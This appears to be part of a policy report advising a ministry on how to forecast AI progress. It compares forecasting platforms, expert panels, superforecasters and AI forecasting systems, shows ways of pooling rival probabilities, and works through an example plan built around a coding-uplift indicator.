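A natural division of labour is for platforms to forecast near-term, checkable events and track opinion over time. Small teams would choose what to measure, judge what the measurements imply about distant milestones, and interpret technical or private evidence. In the ministry's case, a platform would forecast the coding speed-up in mid-2027, and a team would judge how large a speed-up is enough.

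The evidence supports only part of this. Crowds have a mixed record on one-year AI questions, and the XPT's median forecast did not beat a trend line. The ministry should therefore draw its own trend line before it consults a platform. Specialists ranked high in AI Digest's one-year survey, so it helps if some specialists answer a platform's AI questions.

Platforms are useful for following opinion from day to day, but the ministry needs a panel such as LEAP to learn whether the same experts have changed their minds.

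None of the distant milestones has come due, so the argument for using small teams to forecast them rests on what teams can do rather than on their past accuracy. A team can replace a benchmark that has stopped measuring anything useful, while a platform has to keep its question as written. Private evidence, such as METR's access to unreleased models at Anthropic, is a stronger reason to use a team, because adding outside forecasters can't make up for not seeing that evidence.

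| Method | Cost | Speed | Transparency | Useful horizon | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform or market | Free to read, but a new question has to attract forecasters | Immediate for existing questions | Public rules and forecasts, patchy reasons | Months to about two years | Few forecasters, or a question that misses the point |
| Expert panel | High, because organisers must recruit and retain people | Weeks to months | Published questions and reasons | Changes in opinion over years | Too little progress expected, answers soon out of date |
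| Hired superforecasters | Often over $10,000 a question | A week or more | Reasons go to the client | Up to about a year | Staying too close to the status quo |
| Small expert team | Months of specialist work | Weeks to months, then quick updates | High for a published model, low for private data | Years, though untested | Shared assumptions and narrow ranges |
| AI forecasting system | A few dollars a question | Minutes | Long explanations, often secret methods | Months | Leaning on market prices, untested on distant events |

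### AI forecasting systems

AI forecasting systems are a third option besides teams and crowds. Most run a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, in software that makes it search for evidence, split the question into parts and combine several answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A system from another start-up, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong, and the question won't be settled until 2040.

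A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times. AI forecasts cost a few dollars each, so the ministry could ask about every item on its list every month, and ask again with different wording to see whether the answer changes. Metaculus also has an AI tool, Autocast, which forecasts whatever question a user enters. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania used it to forecast the chance of a war between the United States and China.

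AI forecasting systems improved faster than many people expected. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best models on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting. They quoted the election forecaster Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to need one or two years.

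AI systems took nine months to reach rough parity on that test. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the leading system, from the British start-up Cassi, was 0.41, so two equally accurate forecasters would often differ by that much through luck. In February, LEAP's median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the ForecastBench superforecasters by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Matching superforecasters is easier than beating them, but both forecasts now look too late.

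On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. In July, Metaculus's members had given an AI system a 15% chance of winning that contest. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

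In Metaculus's FutureEval contest, the best AI systems compete against hand-picked professionals, who are harder to beat than the Cup's ordinary entrants. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points a question, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 61% chance and giving it 50%. By summer 2026, their lead had shrunk to a statistically insignificant 0.26 points, equivalent to 50.1% rather than 50%, with a p-value of 0.935 according to Wilson. However, four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

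### Market prices and the 2024 baseline

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from one session in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the problem with the old baseline and planned a new session for autumn 2026.

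The most important objection for a buyer is that a system could score well on ForecastBench by repeating the crowd's forecasts. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and participants can see the price or crowd forecast from ten days before their answers are due. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

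In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how much accuracy the participants added to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they had seen, and none was demonstrably more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so the machines had no advantage over them in that respect. These results suggest that when a busy market already covers a question, neither machines nor superforecasters add much.

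Another of Dominus's results is more worrying for the ministry because its questions have no market price. ForecastBench runs some simple models both with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the typical model scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models lack the research software of commercial systems, so the ministry can expect a product like Cassi's to do better. It should still ask the seller for results on questions that had no public forecast to copy.

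### Conditional and distant questions

The longest forecasting horizon in the Metaculus Cup is four months, while timeline forecasts extend over years or decades. Astral Codex Ten reports only one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, and it tested human forecasters, not AI systems. An AI system's success at forecasting next quarter's events is a reason to trust its forecast of the ministry's mid-2027 indicator, but only a weak reason to trust its forecast about AGI in 2045.

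Policymakers also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an AI accident if a licensing law passes. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers there thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The company Cassi disagrees, and no public test has settled the matter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions.

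The ministry wants to know what a licensing law would cause, and even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead it about that. If governments pass such laws mostly after alarming incidents, accidents would be more likely in the futures with a law, even though the law itself made them less likely. Nobody can directly score a forecast of the law's effect, because only one future happens, either with the law or without it. The Forecasting Research Institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

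These systems are particularly weak at forecasting AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. Telling a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't fix this. Researchers at the institute said the system then raises every estimate about AI without working out what would follow.

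For now, the sensible use of an AI system in a timeline forecast is to predict many near-term indicators cheaply and to find evidence that people have missed. People who can defend their conclusions should still judge what those indicators imply for a distant milestone.

### When two forecasts disagree

Suppose the ministry asks two sources for the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028. A specialist team says 60% and an expert panel says 5%. The simplest way to combine them is to average the probabilities:

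(60% + 5%) ÷ 2 = 32.5%

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds, p ÷ (1 − p), are 1.5 for 60% and about 0.053 for 5%. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives

√(1.5 × 0.053) ≈ 0.28

Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.28 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 22%. With a 30% threshold, the ministry would create the unit if it used the first method but not the second.

Averaging probabilities is right when the sources are rival models and one of them is roughly correct. Each model's weight is the chance that it is the correct one. If the ministry thinks the team's and the panel's pictures of AI progress each have a 50% chance of being right, the overall probability is half of 60% plus half of 5%, or 32.5%.

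The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who have each weighed all the evidence they know, because it gives extreme probabilities more weight than the simple average does. Somebody who says 0.1% instead of 5% presumably has a strong reason, but the difference would barely change the simple average. Commenters discussing *Average probabilities, not log odds* report that the geometric mean and the median both beat the simple average on Metaculus's yes-or-no questions.

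That sensitivity is also the method's weakness. If the panel had said 0.05%, the geometric mean would fall from 22% to under 3%, while the average would still be 30%. One careless or stubborn forecaster can almost override everyone else. If there are more than a few sources and some may be badly wrong, the median is a safer choice.

The essay's main objection to the geometric mean is that it can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide the future into AGI before 2035, AGI between 2035 and 2050, and AGI later or never. Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, every period should get a third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Forecasters can make the total 100% by pooling the chances that AGI arrives by 2035 and by 2050, then subtracting to find the chance for each period,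 although the middle period then gets slightly more than the other two.

For the ministry, the simple average is the better choice. The team and the panel probably disagree mainly about whether AI will speed up its own development, so they are more like rival models than like two people with different evidence. Within the panel, whose members answer in the same way from overlapping evidence, the median or the geometric mean makes more sense. An answer of 32.5% is too close to 30% to settle the decision by itself, so the ministry should find out why the two sources disagree before it spends the money.

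### Epoch AI's weights

In a 2023 review, Epoch AI used both methods. It averaged the probabilities from five models, because they started from different assumptions, and took the geometric mean of odds for five judgement-based forecasts. Eight staff members decided how much to trust each source, and the review averaged their weights. The judgement-based forecasts were for transformative AI or AGI:

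| Forecast | Weight | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 0.08 | 40% |

A weighted geometric mean raises each source's odds to the power of its weight before multiplying them. This method gave a pooled chance of 57% by 2050. A weighted average of the probabilities in the table also gives 57%, because the choice of method makes little difference when the sources roughly agree.

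The weights were personal opinions about sources whose long-range forecasts nobody could check. One staff member gave Cotra's forecast a weight of 0.47, and two others gave it 0.05. Epoch AI also warned that the sources were forecasting slightly different events. Samotsvety, for example, forecast the arrival of a machine that could pass a hard Turing test against a highly able person with access to experts.

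Giving every source some weight can make a combined forecast worse. In the FutureEval contest, the ten best AI systems together almost matched the professionals, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 systems lost to them by 12 points a question. The ministry should leave out a source unless it has reason to think the source adds information that the others lack.

### Sources that read one another

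The five forecasts in the table are not fully independent. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their success on Metaculus. Karnofsky drew on Cotra's model, which also received half the weight among the five models in the other half of the review.

Combining sources that agree as if they were independent can produce a forecast that is far too confident. Suppose the ministry, a specialist team, a platform and a panel all start with a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, or odds of 1 to 4. The team, the platform and the panel then each move to 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, multiplying their odds by about 2.7.

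If the three had found separate evidence, the ministry should multiply its own odds by 2.7 three times:

0.25 × 2.67³ ≈ 4.7, or a probability of about 83%

If all three moved because of the same METR report, they provide only one piece of evidence, and the answer is 40%. An average or a median would also give 40%, so those methods avoid the worst error, which is counting the report three times. But they can still give a single report too much influence. If ten sources rely on it and one relies on different evidence, the ten will dominate the result.

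The ministry can reduce the problem by asking what led each source to change its forecast. It should group sources that changed for the same reason, pool the forecasts within each group, then pool the group results. It can also ask a few forecasters for their numbers before they look at Metaculus or at one another's work. It should treat AI systems the same way, since two products may use the same language model and find the same web pages.

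### A worked plan

The ministry can do better by asking why the forecasts of 60% and 5% differ than by averaging them. In January 2027, it asks the team to name a measurable indicator that would soon show whether the team's model is on track.

The team chooses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In Kokotajlo's simple calculation of August 2026, uplift was 2x and uplift minus 1 doubled every five months. By mid-June 2027, ten months later, it should have doubled twice:

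1 + 2² = 5x

The team proposes a slightly easier test, an uplift of at least 4x. It gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028 if uplift passes the test, and a 10% chance if it fails.

The ministry posts the test as a question on a forecasting platform. It has to specify which evaluator's estimate will count, which companies and employees the estimate must cover, and what happens if the evaluator publishes nothing. These details matter because employees' own estimates of uplift tend to be much higher than measured ones. The ministry also asks an AI system to forecast the question and check its wording for ambiguities.

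By March, the platform gives the test a 25% chance of success. Combining that with the team's two probabilities gives

0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 10% = 25%

This is below 30%, so the ministry doesn't create the unit yet. It should reopen the question if the platform's forecast rises to one in three, because the combined probability would then reach 30%.

The calculation also explains much of the original disagreement. For the team's overall forecast to be 60%, it must think there is an 83% chance that uplift will pass the test:

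(60 − 10) ÷ (70 − 10) ≈ 0.83

The team (83%) and the platform (25%) therefore disagree about a result that the ministry will learn in June. The panel's 5% is lower than the 10% the team would give even after a failed test, so the panel must also doubt the team's view of how uplift leads to an Automated Coder. The June result can't settle that doubt, so the ministry should ask panellists for their reasons.

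Suppose the evaluator reports 3x in June. The test has failed, and the team has to update its model. If uplift really was 2x in August 2026, uplift minus 1 has doubled only once in ten months. Getting from 2 to the 19 that the model requires takes another 3.25 doublings:

3.25 × 10 months ≈ 32 months, or early 2030

But the starting figure may have been wrong. If uplift was only 1.5x in August 2026, uplift minus 1 has grown from 0.5 to 2. That is two doublings in ten months, exactly the pace the team expected. The remaining wait is then

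3.25 × 5 months ≈ 16 months, or October 2028

The Automated Coder falls well outside the ministry's period under one explanation and just inside it under the other, so the team should rerun its model before the ministry relies on the 10%. The ministry can tell the two explanations apart only if the same evaluator measures uplift twice by the same method. That alone would make a first measurement in January worth paying for.

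The ministry should then repeat the process with new indicators before its next budget.

### Do platforms change enough decisions to be worth paying for?

The argument against spending money on forecasting platforms is that hardly anyone seems to act on their forecasts, and a more accurate probability has no practical value if it doesn't change what anyone does. Few institutions hire superforecasters, and Astral Codex Ten remarks that it makes the news when one does.

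A probability by itself is hard to use. Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with Preseen, argues that decision makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less likely. A single number is more useful to researchers who study accuracy.

People may also ignore a forecast they dislike. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. The blog's author, whose allies were putting much of their money and effort into such a treaty, neither gave up on it nor fully trusted the numbers. That may have been reasonable, because a 2% chance of something very valuable can justify a campaign, and the forecasts didn't cover how much the campaign would raise the chance. Still, the example shows that a forecast can be clear, relevant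 and easy to get and yet not change a decision.

The best reply is that a few changed decisions can pay for many unused forecasts. If the ministry had relied on the team's 60%, it would have spent $30 million on the unit. If 25% is the right probability, going without the unit has an expected cost of $25 million, so the platform's forecast saves $5 million on average. A set of questions that costs $100,000 and has a one-in-20 chance of changing a decision like this would therefore have an expected benefit of $250,000.

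This reply works only if the platform's forecast is better than one the ministry could have had for free. A trend line or an existing Metaculus question might have produced the same 25%. The reply also fails if the ministry could have delayed its decision until after June without losing anything, because it could then have waited for the result, and the platform's forecast would have been worth almost nothing.

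Cheap AI forecasts weaken the case for paying people to answer routine questions. Some buyers seem to find AI forecasts useful. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the start-up Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. Platforms would still be useful for running public contests that show which AI systems deserve trust, and for providing a shared forecast when rival systems disagree. They also supply prices that AI systems use, so if a buyer stops funding platforms and relies on AI forecasts instead, those forecasts may get worse.

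The objection is strongest against general questions such as "When will AGI arrive?", which attract the most attention but are rarely tied to a particular decision. More money for those questions would probably affect very few decisions. A funder who wants to affect decisions should pay for questions that a named official has asked for, and have that official write down in advance which answer would change the plan.
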